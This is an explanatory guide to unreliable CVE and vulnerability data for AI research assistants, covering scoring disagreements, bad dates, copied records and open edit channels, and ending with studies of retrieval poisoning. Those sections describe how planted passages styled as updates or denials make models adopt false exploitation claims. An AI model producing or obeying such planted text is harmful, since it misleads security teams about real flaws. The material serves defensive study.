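A CVSS 3.1 score combines eight properties of a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker needs an account or whether a victim has to click something. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the ratings of 44,180 vulnerabilities that both the NVD and a CNA had scored by January 2025. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the CNA's rating of the median vulnerability differed from the NVD's in at least one property.

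That figure gives a CNA with a few records as much weight as one with thousands. Counting vulnerabilities is more useful to someone looking up a single flaw. In the subset of the data Zhang and colleagues used for their statistical models, the final scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 vulnerabilities, or 61%.

The disagreement seems to have fallen since then, but much of the fall may come from how it was measured. The share of CNAs that typically disagreed with the NVD fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% between February 2025 and March 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions may be the reason. But the comparison counts a score supplied only by the CNA as one the NVD agrees with, because many users read it that way. The NVD has scored a shrinking share of new records since early 2024, so more records now count as agreement simply because they have only one score.

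Missing scores are common. Of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, 64% had no score from the NVD, according to a Sonatype study reported in ITPro's *The CVE system isn't working*. When the NVD did add a score, it took more than six weeks on average.

Zhang and colleagues also examined CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. They asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to rate it too. The sources disagreed about how complex the attack is and what privileges it requires. The scores below come from applying the CVSS formula to their ratings.

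| Source | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the analysts give the same overall score even though they disagree about both properties, so an assistant should compare the individual ratings as well as the overall scores. The analysts rated the required privileges "high" because the attacker must already have full control inside the container, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether its containers are at risk.

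The wording of the description probably influenced the ratings. Red Hat and SUSE used the same description and rated the complexity as high, while the NVD and Canonical shared a different description and rated the complexity as low. NVD analysts told the researchers that they may have to assume the worst case when a description lacks important details.

Two different scores can also both be correct. A Linux distribution may switch on a protection that makes an attack harder, so a lower score is right for its users. In other cases, one CVE record covers both a difficult attack and an easy one, and each organisation scores a different attack.

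A single organisation can also rate matching vulnerabilities inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft vulnerabilities with identical descriptions, weakness types and products. In 75 of 159 groups, Microsoft had rated the members differently. An assistant therefore cannot reliably work out a missing score from the description. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, often disagrees with the NVD on whether a victim has to do something for an attack to work. When the researchers rebuilt an existing model that predicts ratings from descriptions, its accuracy on that point fell by about 40% for Wordfence's records.

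### Dates that mean different things

In November 2026, MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication timestamps (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). The errors come from an old system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027. The affected records are the ones that need the most checking, because MITRE handles requests for software whose makers are not CNAs. An assistant should not use these timestamps to decide, for instance, whether an exploit appeared before the vulnerability became public. The CVE Program had already posted a notice in September 2024 about incorrect dates in records from before 2023.

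Even an accurate date may not be the one the user needs. The CVE Program's publication date is when a record first appeared in the CVE List, while the NVD's is when the record reached the NVD. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2828* (2026) shows both versions of one record. Wordfence reserved the number in February 2026 and rejected it on 4 May as issued in error. The CVE record has no publication date, but the NVD's copy, created eight minutes after the rejection, has a "published" date of 4 May. An assistant that read only that field could report that a new vulnerability was published that day.

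GitHub's dates have a similar problem, since an advisory dated 2022 may describe a much older flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of 35,774 GitHub-reviewed advisories, found an isolated jump in the number of advisories that year, which occurred because GitHub automatically imported old entries from the NVD.

### Why copies do not count as confirmation

The NVD's records all derive from the CVE List, GitHub also takes in CVE records, and OSV imports GitHub's advisories. Other services combine these databases. One of them, cve.now's *A free CVE feed for agents*, merges all four and adds summaries written by a language model. An agent could therefore find the same version range in all five places when only one person had assessed it.

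Suppose anyone who works out a version range gets it wrong one time in five. Five people working independently would all be wrong about once in 3,000 cases, and they would rarely make the same mistake. But if one person works out the range and four databases copy it, all five versions of the range are wrong one time in five, so the copies don't make it more likely to be correct.

Shared wording, identical links, matching mistakes and timestamps only minutes apart suggest that one entry came from another. But a database can copy one field and produce another itself. The NVD takes its description from the CVE record but may calculate its own severity score, which is then a second opinion about severity only. A source counts as independent for a field if someone there examined the evidence, for example by reading the code or testing the package.

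Copying can also remove information. *Never Emitted* (2026), a paper about GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records, cites a user's complaint that the records lacked information shown on the advisory page. If an entry seems incomplete, the assistant should open the original.

### A procedure for each field

Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which source to prefer when severity scores conflict. The same approach works for other fields in a vulnerability record, as long as the assistant keeps the values it does not use.

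1. **Collect the values.** For each one, the assistant should save the source, the time of retrieval and the date of the source's last change. It should also group entries that appear to copy each other and count each group once.

2. **Match the product name.** The best starting point is the exact package name and ecosystem on the installed system. The assistant can then look for the corresponding CPE, and it should report any doubtful match.

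3. **Find the affected and fixed versions.** Whoever built the installed copy usually knows best. For a package from a Linux distribution, this is the distribution, and for software built from the original code, it is the maintainers. Their advisory should take priority, preferably in a form they have signed. If there is none, a reviewed GitHub advisory is usually more useful for packages than a CPE range. When sources still conflict, someone should check whether the installed code contains the fix.

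4. **Compare the severity ratings.** The assistant should prefer a rating for the product as the user runs it, and explain which properties are in dispute. If there is only one score, it should name the organisation that supplied it. Scores need a date too, since Red Hat changed its rating of an invented SQLite flaw within days.

5. **Label the dates.** "Published in the CVE List", "added to the NVD" and "fixed by the maker" are separate events. For the release of a fix, the maker's own date is best. The assistant should treat the publication time in a recent MITRE record as approximate.

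6. **Report any conflict that remains.** If the affected versions are still in doubt, the team should treat the software as affected until someone has checked. An unnecessary update usually costs less than a missed vulnerability.

For the image library, a good answer would be: "Version 1.3.7 is probably safe. The maintainers list the flaw as fixed from 1.3.5 onwards in the 1.3 branch. The CVE record lists every version before 1.4.2 as affected, probably because it leaves out the backported fix. I have not checked whether your copy contains the fix."

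## Open edits, planted sentences and copied advisory pages

An outsider can put text where an assistant will read it by requesting a CVE record, proposing a change to a GitHub advisory, getting a link onto a site that collects material about vulnerabilities, or publishing a web page. Staff at MITRE and GitHub review the requests and proposed changes, but links and web pages often appear without review. Attackers have used such links to make malicious PoCs look respectable. Much of the other damage seems accidental, as when a news report misstates a number from somebody's research.

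### Who can add text, and who reviews it

| Way in | Open to | Review before publication | Where the text goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's request form | Anyone with a Google account | MITRE's team | The CVE List, then the NVD, GitHub, OSV and many other sites |
| Edit to a GitHub advisory | Anyone with a GitHub account | GitHub's curators | OSV and the alerts that developers receive |
| Repository named after a CVE | Anyone with a GitHub account | None on some sites | Lists of PoCs on sites such as Feedly and Vulnmon |
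| New web page | Anyone | None | Search results, summaries and the references in CVE records |

MITRE introduced its current request form in May 2026. According to MITRE, a request may be delayed if it lacks a problem type, vendor, product name, version, description or reference link, but a severity score is optional. Before entering any details, the requester receives a tracking number that begins with "CAN", so a CAN number on a web page shows only that somebody opened a request.

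The Google login shows only that the requester controls an account. Berger criticised the form for having no real identity verification. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* says that an organisation may have to prove that it controls its internet domain, but this check is not meant for individuals. Requesters can also use the form to suggest changes to existing records.

The required reference link can make a weak report look better supported than it is. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* (2026) requires each record to have at least one public reference with enough information to support its content, but the rules on references do not require that someone other than the requester wrote the reference. An assistant that followed the link in one of the false SQLite records would have found a second document by the same author that agreed with the record.

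*CVE-2026-51294*, a page by the security company Wiz about one of these records, cites a report that the German and Dutch cyber security agencies issued advisories based on the batch and later withdrew them.

A participant in Hipp's forum thread wrote that MITRE's records had for years contained invented links to vendors' websites, and that MITRE itself seemed to have added them. Some of the links reportedly led to unrelated domains or to domains that did not exist. The participant gave no examples, and nobody in the thread confirmed the claim. If it is true, an outsider could register one of the nonexistent domains and control a page that an official record cites.

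### Edits to GitHub's advisories

Outsiders have been able to propose edits to GitHub's advisories since 2022. GitHub lets contributors suggest changes to any detail, including the affected versions, and asks them for a reason. The form turns the changes into a pull request, which GitHub's curators can accept or refuse. If the advisory came from a project's own repository, GitHub also notifies the original publisher, who does not have to respond. GitHub's *Advisory Database* accepts these edits only for the package ecosystems it supports.

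GitHub's curators compare each advisory's versions with the release history and look for duplicates. They hold outside edits to the same standard, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*. They use AI tools for research but make every decision themselves. From March to May 2026 they made more than 6,000 decisions a month, but a meaningful share of advisories still waited several weeks.

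GitHub says the quality of its reviewed advisories has not fallen. Its account gives no figures for how many proposed edits were mistaken or malicious, or how many of those the curators accepted, so the review is hard to judge by its results.

A bad edit could do a lot of harm because the database supplies the security checks in npm and NuGet, two systems for distributing packages, and Dependabot, which warns developers about vulnerable packages, according to a GitHub statement quoted by The Cyber Post. An attacker would probably prefer to make the range of affected versions too narrow, since some developers would then get no alert for a real flaw and would have no reason to look for one. Making the range too broad would cause false alarms, and developers might complain.

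Pull requests are public before anyone reviews them. An assistant that searches GitHub should use the published advisory and ignore proposed changes to it, even if they sound authoritative.

### Getting a link onto a trusted site

Sites that collect material about each CVE may look for new exploit code automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes 49 malicious repositories, many of them offered as PoCs, with names such as "poc-CVE-2024-5057". In 2024, Feedly Threat Intelligence and Vulnmon automatically listed several of them as PoCs for the corresponding vulnerabilities because of these names, so the attacker didn't have to contact either site.

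Datadog points out that neither service vouches for the code it lists. A repository may be listed only because its name contains the vulnerability's number. But people were more likely to run the code once a familiar site had linked to it, and an assistant could make the same mistake by treating the link as a recommendation.

Some sites also invite corrections from readers. The security company Positive Technologies, for example, asks for them under its vulnerability descriptions. An assistant can't tell from the page whether a reader supplied part of the text, which is another reason to look for the original.

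### Advertisements in CVE descriptions

VulDB sells vulnerability data and is also a CNA, so it can publish CVE records without using MITRE's form. On 27 March 2026, an analyst at VulnDB, a different database, noticed that the description of CVE-2026-4963 ended with an advertisement for VulDB. Jericho's *Wait… We Needed That CNA Rule?!* lists 26 records from 22 to 27 March that had contained such sentences. CVE-2026-4965 had "Once again VulDB remains the best source for vulnerability data." Other sentences cited unnamed companies or an unspecified "statistical analysis".

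The sentences broke rule 5.2.6 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* (2025), the edition then in force. The rule bans descriptions from including anything not relevant to the vulnerability, such as advertising. The August 2026 edition keeps the ban. The CNA's supervising organisation must review serious or repeated breaches, and the CVE Board may expel the CNA. Enforcement happens after publication, so it depends on somebody noticing the text.

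Someone removed the sentence from CVE-2026-4963 within hours. The public change log attributes the removal to an automated process, so it does not show whether VulDB or MITRE made the change. Jericho thought it was probably VulDB, based on circumstantial evidence.

Jericho also guessed that the sentences might be an attempt to influence language models, because they were removed quickly, even though they looked like ordinary search engine spam. Text that appears only briefly can still reach programs that copy the CVE List continuously, and some of those copies may enter a model's training data or a retrieval index. Jericho offers no direct evidence of VulDB's intentions.

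A mistake in VulDB's software would explain the episode at least as well. The same sentences appear on VulDB's website, including in its entry for a Chromium flaw and at the end of a page about errors in other databases. VulDB's article *National Vulnerability Database* ends with the claim about companies in its Japanese version and the claim about statistical analysis in its Russian version. The software therefore probably picks a sentence from a stock list and adds it to each page. It may have sent some of these sentences to the CVE List by accident, and anyone correcting that mistake would also have acted quickly. This would explain how the sentences reached the records, but not whether VulDB wrote them for customers, search engines or language models.

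One of these advertisements remains on the page of a withdrawn vulnerability record. VulDB's *CVE-2026-1452* (2026) reproduces a notice that the number was issued in error and that all descriptions have been removed, and the claim about statistical analysis appears on the next line.

The sentences contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would probably miss them. An assistant recommending a data source could retrieve several of these records and mistake one company's slogans for independent findings. It should use a CVE description only for facts about the flaw.

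### How explainer pages are made

Many sites publish a page for every CVE number. A program fetches each new record, puts its fields into a template, and often has a language model write a description and some advice. This works reasonably well when the record is informative, but the program may still fill every heading on the page when the record contains little information.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-11965* (2024) appears to be an example. It covers CVE-2023-22507, a rejected record with no details, and gives the vendor and product as "Undefined". The description begins "The provided information does not contain details about the issue", which reads like a language model's reply to an empty form. The recommendations section says there is no information about a newer version with a fix. A person reading the whole page would probably notice the problem, but an assistant that retrieved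 only the recommendation could tell a user that CVE-2023-22507 is a real flaw that is still unpatched.

Other sites combine several articles into one summary. ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Fake CVEs Mislead SQLite Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) groups pages from JFrog, The Register, SQLite's forum and two other sites, and lists their similarity as 90%. Some of the functions named in the false reports were in the cited version of SQLite and others were added in later versions, but the summary says JFrog showed that the functions were fictitious. An assistant that searched a current copy of SQLite for `jsonBlobEdit()` would find it and might wrongly conclude that JFrog had made a mistake.

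Explainer pages can also be accurate and useful. Wiz stated clearly on its page for CVE-2026-51294 that the record had been rejected, and advised teams to treat any scanner alert about it as a false positive.

Search engines keep the details of their ranking secret, but these pages have some obvious advantages. The CVE number is in the title and usually in the web address, and the text answers common questions about affected versions and fixes in plain sentences. A site that covers every record also has pages on obscure flaws that few people have written about. The maintainers may have described the fix in a change log that never mentions the CVE number, perhaps because they fixed the bug before the number existed. A retrieval system that ranks text by how well it matches the question will tend to rank the explainer page above the change log, although the change log is better evidence.

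These examples show what can go wrong on explainer pages, but not how often. To measure that, someone would have to take a random sample of CVE numbers, compare every claim on a site's pages with the CVE record and the maker's advisory, and count errors, omissions and unsupported additions separately. The sample should include rejected and disputed records, since a site could handle ordinary records well and still mishandle these.

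### How 47,300 repositories became fake

In October 2022, researchers at Leiden University published a study of GitHub repositories that offered proof-of-concept (PoC) exploits for known vulnerabilities. The first version classified 4,893 of 47,313 repositories, or 10.3%, as malicious. Tech Newsday gave the right numbers in the text of its article, but its headline, *Researchers discover over 47,300 GitHub repositories offering fake PoC exploits* (2022), applied the finding to every repository in the study.

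The June 2023 revision of *Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) reports 899 malicious repositories out of 47,285, or 1.9%. Tech Newsday had reported that 1,398 repositories contained malicious program files, more than the revised total for all types of malicious code. The revised study leaves out program files that antivirus services recognise as known hacking tools or as exploits for the flaw in question, which may explain part of the drop.

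Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre (HKCERT) introduced a less obvious error when it republished a report from the news site BleepingComputer as *Thousands of GitHub repositories deliver fake PoC exploits with malware*.

| Claim | Leiden study | Tech Newsday | HKCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories examined | 47,313, later 47,285 | Over 47,300 | A little over 47,300 |
| Number judged malicious | 4,893, later 899 | All in the headline, 4,893 in the text | "Thousands" |
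| Meaning of the percentage | Share of repositories: 10.3%, later 1.9% | Not given | Chance of infection: up to 10.3% |
| What was wrong with them | Harmful code beyond what the exploit needed | Fake exploits | Malware instead of a PoC |

The chance of infection depends on which repositories people choose and whether they run the code, so it can differ from the 10.3% share of repositories. It could be far lower if most people used a few well-known, safe PoCs, or higher if attackers made their repositories popular.

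The word "fake" is also used for two different faults: code that doesn't work and code that attacks the person running it. The Leiden researchers were looking for the second kind, which can include a working exploit. Datadog found repositories that contained a hidden back door and an exploit that probably worked. An assistant that equated "malicious" with "fake" might decide that a PoC was safe because it worked.

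Tech Newsday's text and HKCERT's percentage matched the first version of the study, so anyone checking the numbers in October 2022 would have found no error. The numbers became outdated when the researchers revised the study, and neither site updated its page.

### How 55 advisories became SQLite records

JFrog tested six SQLite records and judged that 54 of the 55 advisories from the same GitHub account were fabricated. Coopersmith noted that some of the advisories covered libraw and the audio library ESP32-audioI2S, and that only some of the 55 had become CVE records. JFrog's article names no affected product other than SQLite, so readers could easily assume that all 55 advisories concerned it.

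Noqta's *AI Slop CVEs* (2026) summarised JFrog's result as 54 of 55 "SQLite CVEs" being fabricated. *Fake SQLite CVEs Rated 9.8 Critical Made It Into NVD* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, which sells code-checking software, states in its summary that 54 fabricated SQLite advisories were in the NVD and CISA feeds. That adds a second error, since some of the advisories had not become CVE records when JFrog published its findings. Both articles describe the 55 advisories more accurately further down, so an assistant that retrieved only the opening of either would get the least accurate version.

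Retellings changed other details too. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* is a short notice from another security company.

| Detail | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Date of JFrog's article | 30 July | 3 August (Noqta) |
| Severity of the six records | Three critical, three high | "Six phantom criticals" (Noqta) |
| Score of CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 in JFrog's table; 10.0 from Red Hat, later lowered to 7.6 | 10.0, with no mention of Red Hat (Truesec) |
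| Arrival of the missing function | More than two years after version 3.41.0 | A year after (The Next Web) |
| CNAs that rely on trust | Most of those that handle other people's code | Most CNAs (Hyrax) |

The last of these errors is in a direct quotation. Coopersmith's remark about an "honor system" was limited to organisations that assign numbers to flaws in software they didn't make. Hyrax cut that limit without marking the omission, so the quotation also seems to cover software makers that test reports about their own products. Quotation marks therefore don't guarantee exact wording, and an assistant should copy a quotation from the original where it can.

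Most of these slips would not affect anyone's work, but the missing product names could, because a company that uses libraw would have no reason to read about fake SQLite records. An assistant that had only Noqta's summary would not connect a suspicious libraw record with the account JFrog investigated. The Next Web got the date of the function wrong, but it named libraw and described the third product as an Arduino audio decoder, so on this point it was more useful than JFrog's own article.

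### Checking a page

Before relying on an explainer page or news report, an assistant should find out where each important claim came from. Tech Newsday cites BleepingComputer, which was reporting on the Leiden study, so the assistant would need to go back two steps to reach the study. If a page gives no source for a claim, the assistant can treat the claim as a lead, but not as evidence.

The page's date matters because the original may have changed since. An article from October 2022 predates the Leiden researchers' revision of June 2023, and a page written on 30 July 2026 predates MITRE's rejection of the SQLite records the next day. For a CVE record, the assistant should compare the page's date with the date of the record's last change. The record's publication time is a poor substitute because, as Gooding reported, it is wrong in most of MITRE's recent records.

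A good page links to the primary source for a vulnerability, either the CVE record or the vendor's advisory. The assistant should open the link and confirm that it leads to that source for the same CVE number, not to another summary. If the CNA has since rejected the record, the page's description no longer has official support, however detailed it is.

Finally, the assistant should list any claim on the page that the primary source lacks. Such a claim may still be true. Hyrax quotes Berger on how easy it has become to produce a convincing advisory, a quotation that is not in JFrog's article. But Hyrax also lists The Register as a source, and The Next Web attributes the same point to Berger, so the remark is probably genuine. Noqta's claim that the account posted its 55 advisories in four days is harder to trace, because JFrog wrote only of "the past few days". An assistant could leave that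 detail out without loss. If the extra claim is about a fixed version or a workaround, the assistant should look for the maker's own statement before anyone acts on the claim.

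## When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

An assistant may retrieve a document that contradicts what its language model learned in training. The model's information may be out of date, or the document may be false. If the model learned nothing about the vulnerability, which is normal for a new one, it has nothing to check the document against. No fixed rule for choosing between the model and the document works in every case. When the two conflict, the assistant should look for more evidence and, if it finds none, show the user both claims.

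### Why one rule is not enough

| Situation | Example | Always trust the retrieved text | Always trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record changed after training | The model learned that CVE-2026-51302 was critical, but MITRE has since rejected it | Right | Wrong |
| The document is false | The model learned how attackers exploit Log4Shell, a famous flaw in Log4j, but a planted page denies that they can | Wrong | Right |
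| The model learned nothing | The flaw became public last week | Right only if the text is right | Wrong, because the model invents an answer |

Trusting the retrieved text is the better rule for most questions about vulnerabilities, because records change and most flaws are too new or too obscure for a model to know well. But this rule lets an attacker control the answer whenever the assistant retrieves the attacker's page.

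By default, recent models almost always accept supplied text that contradicts what they learned. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the false sentence, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate further, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model.

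These results show that the wording of a prompt can determine whether a model relies on the supplied text or on what it learned in training. Using the supplied text isn't necessarily a sign of gullibility, because someone who puts a sentence in front of a question usually wants the model to use it. The models were also more likely to abandon an answer they had given from memory when the fact was obscure than when it was famous, and most CVE records are obscure.

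A model's outdated information may be harder to correct than these figures suggest. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text influences models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. If that is true of CVE records, a model would keep using its old information in exactly the cases where it should use the retrieved text. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people had edited a fact's entry had no such effect, but most of those facts were stable. Neither result comes from vulnerability records.

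A model's answers can also contradict each other when the same question is worded differently, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists as a separate kind of knowledge conflict. An assistant can quickly test for this by asking the model about a vulnerability in two or three ways without giving it any documents. If the answers describe different products, the model probably learned nothing reliable about the flaw.

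### What a model invents when it knows nothing

In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT without retrieval between April and June 2024. They gave it 100 real CVE numbers and 100 made up by a script and absent from the NVD. ChatGPT wrote plausible advisories for 96 of the real numbers and 97 of the made-up ones. When the researchers asked whether the made-up numbers were real, it flagged none as fake. A single evaluator judged plausibility, which meant only that an advisory was consistent and believable.

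For 95 of the 100 real numbers, ChatGPT's description had nothing to do with the actual vulnerability, so it was inventing advisories for real numbers as well as fake ones. The prompt probably encouraged this, because it required six labelled fields, including the affected product and the severity, and allowed no other output. That left no obvious place for an answer of "I don't know".

ChatGPT seemed to do much better in the opposite direction, giving the correct CVE number for 94 of 100 real advisories. But the paper's example advisory has the CVE number in its first line, so the model only had to copy it if the researchers left that line in.

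These results are for a 2024 model, and newer ones may answer "I don't know" more often. But Fayyazi and colleagues found similar made-up answers from Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025. They asked it about CVE-2024-5756, a flaw in a WordPress email plugin that lets attackers read the site's database. Without retrieved documents, Gemma described an attack on VMware ESXi, which runs virtual machines. A general page about CVEs did not change its answer. When the researchers supplied the description of a flaw in another WordPress plugin, Gemma attributed that flaw to CVE-2024-5756.

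Web search does not reliably fix this. When Fayyazi and colleagues used ChatGPT's search tool, it often retrieved records with the right final digits but the wrong year. For example, a question about the nonexistent CVE-2027-30066 could return the real CVE-2025-30066. They do not report a rate.

A few lines of ordinary code can prevent this mistake by comparing the full CVE number in the question with the number in each retrieved record and discarding any record that does not match. If no records are left, the assistant should report that it found no published record. The user may have mistyped the number, a CNA may have reserved it without publishing anything, or somebody may have invented it.

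### Estimating how much came from the documents

LEA, the method that Fayyazi and colleagues use to attribute an answer to its sources, works on tokens, the words or parts of words into which a language model splits text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. LEA uses the vectors from the first layer and examines the answer one token at a time:

1. It checks whether adding up multiples of the question's vectors can produce the token's vector. If so, it credits the token to the question.
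2. If not, it adds the vectors of the retrieved text and checks again. If the combination now works, it credits the token to the retrieved text.
3. It credits any remaining token to the model's own knowledge.

Each source's share is the fraction of the answer's tokens credited to it. At the first layer, a vector mostly reflects which token it stands for, so LEA probably works much like counting the words the answer shares with each source.

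To make the shares more informative, the researchers excluded common words such as "the" and words that the retrieved text had not made more likely. The cut-off that best separated answers based on the correct NVD description from the rest was then a retrieved share of 12% to 13%, depending on the model. Even for the smallest model, Llama, this cut-off classified 92.7% of the test answers correctly.

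LEA measures shared wording, so its weakness with wrong descriptions is to be expected. An answer can repeat a wrong document as closely as a right one, and the retrieved shares looked almost the same in both cases.

A low share is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be made up rather than drawn from the retrieved documents, but a high share shows only that the retrieved text overrode what the model had learned. LEA also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so a team can use it with open models but not with most commercial ones.

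### Training a model to prefer the newer record

In *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem of outdated knowledge. By their count, the records of more than 30,000 of the over 200,000 vulnerabilities discovered in the past decade have changed. They collected older records that had changed by the end of 2024, kept those with a high severity rating (the paper gives both 1,060 and 1,260 as the total), and paired the old version of each record with the new one.

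Their method has two stages. The first improves retrieval, which often confuses records with neighbouring CVE numbers because their texts are so similar. The researchers kept the text of each record together as far as possible and labelled it with its CVE number. They also combined two searches, giving 75% of the weight to matching words and 25% to similar meaning.

The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train two small models. DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Here, the preferred answer came from the updated record and the other from the old one.

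The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness and for faithfulness, which is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved text supported.

| Method | Model | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| Preference training only | Mistral 8B | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Basic retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Improved retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.49 |
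| Improved retrieval and preference training | Mistral 8B | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The paper's text says correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and faithfulness from 0.36 to 0.88. Its results table swaps the two measures, and the table is probably right, because the 0.36 belongs to a model that used no retrieval and so has no faithfulness score.

Most of the improvement in correctness came from finding the right record. With the same model, better retrieval raised the score from 0.28 to 0.83, though the basic system was a weak baseline because it retrieved almost none of the facts it needed. Preference training did not help on its own. Faithfulness was higher when it was combined with better retrieval, but that system also used a different model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the training.

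An assistant that has a CVE number can avoid much of this difficulty by requesting that exact record from the CVE Program. Similarity search is more useful when the user describes a flaw without giving its number.

Preference training could also teach a model to accept a false claim because it looks like an update, a risk the paper does not test. Every pair came from official sources, so the newer version was always the one to prefer. Some attacks now present false claims as updates.

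### When a planted document succeeds

A planted document succeeds only if the system retrieves it and the model then adopts its claim. PoisonedRAG, an influential early attack, was designed to achieve both. According to *TRIS* (2026), the attacker adds a few documents written to rank highly for a chosen question, and the model then gives the attacker's answer instead of the true one.

One retrieved document can be enough to override what a model learned. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote false passages styled as updates. Each passage stated the accepted answer, described invented events that had supposedly overturned it, and named several authorities that supposedly agreed with the new answer. The attack succeeded for 61% to 91% of general-knowledge questions, depending on the model and question set.

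Retrieval was easy in those tests because the system searched only 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, while the full collections contain millions. The attack was least successful on the largest set, although the sets also had different questions. All four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested passages of up to 100 words that named the correct answer and then denied it. No single style of attack worked best across all eight models. The researchers also tried five defences, such as rewording the question before the search or taking a vote among separate groups of passages. The defences reduced the number of successful attacks, but each let some through.

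For a new vulnerability, getting a planted page retrieved is probably easier than getting the model to rely on it. The question usually contains a CVE number, and in the first few days only a handful of pages may mention that number. A planted page that repeats it has little competition, so the result depends mainly on whether the model relies on the page.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied this conflict using agents that plan attacks on vulnerable software. For each of 11 real vulnerabilities, they wrote a false account of how exploitation works, often describing a protection that would supposedly block the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false accounts of three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell, but accepted them for seven of the eight flaws that were newer than its training data. It refuted the eighth, about a flaw in the database Redis, using what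 it had learned about how Redis isolates scripts, though an earlier Claude model had accepted that account.

The researchers attribute the pattern to what the agent can check. An agent can test a claim about source code by reading the code, and may reject a claim about familiar software from memory. It has more trouble with claims about how an outside component behaves when it runs. In one of their practice challenges, the agent retrieved the false document but found code that contradicted it. In another, the agent adopted a false claim about how a system library reads internet addresses written in hexadecimal, which nothing in the challenge files contradicted.

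The CVE results are based on only 11 cases, and the researchers categorized each claim partly by whether the model had adopted it, so the categories explain these results better than they predict new ones. In some of the other tests, the researchers removed correct documents that would have competed with the false one. This reasonably imitates the first hours after a flaw becomes public, but not a search about a well-known vulnerability.

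Two defences worked under certain conditions. When the researchers told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not, adoption fell from 100% to about zero on five practice challenges where the agent had source code or other local evidence to use. Retrieving several documents also helped, provided that some of them were correct. However, extra text can also increase errors. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), adding exploit code to prompts for detection rules raised the rate of invented details from 2.81% to 12.91%.

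None of the agents that Park and colleagues tested tried to inspect the exact version of the component or run it, though either check could have exposed some of the false claims. Part of the problem was therefore that the agents did not look for evidence, and a better procedure can change that.

### When the wording changes the severity

A document can also mislead without containing a false statement. Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, and usually pay more for serious ones, so they have a reason to describe the worst that might happen. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to score 240 such reports and compared their scores with those the vendor and the reporter had agreed on.

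The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Most errors overstated the severity, and every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

The researchers examined four reports closely and found three mistakes that raised the scores:

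- **Treating a possible consequence as a demonstrated one.** One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that this might allow further attacks. The agreed rating was that no confidential data leaked, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high.
- **Confusing serious damage with wider reach.** CVSS has a property called scope, which records whether an attack crosses from one security authority into another. The models marked scope as changed because the damage was severe.
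- **Assuming the worst about missing facts.** If a report did not explain who could reach the vulnerable function, the models tended to choose the more dangerous possibility.

The main test cannot show how much of the error came from the wording, because it did not compare different descriptions of the same flaw. A small follow-up made that comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was given a report that someone could change an account's email address without entering a password. It inferred that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers put the reporter's claims and the observed effects in separate fields, the score fell to 4.2. With an earlier version, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, the model scored the flaw 2.4.

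It is unclear which score was best, because the published ratings for that flaw were 3.5 from the NVD and 8.1 from the bug bounty platform. But a difference of almost four points between the scores for versions of the same report is a good reason not to treat a model's score as a measurement.

Official descriptions, by contrast, often leave out facts that the score depends on. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight properties in a CVSS score. GPT-5 was the most accurate, averaging 79% per property, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common value. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have got all eight right for only about 15% of the vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same records.

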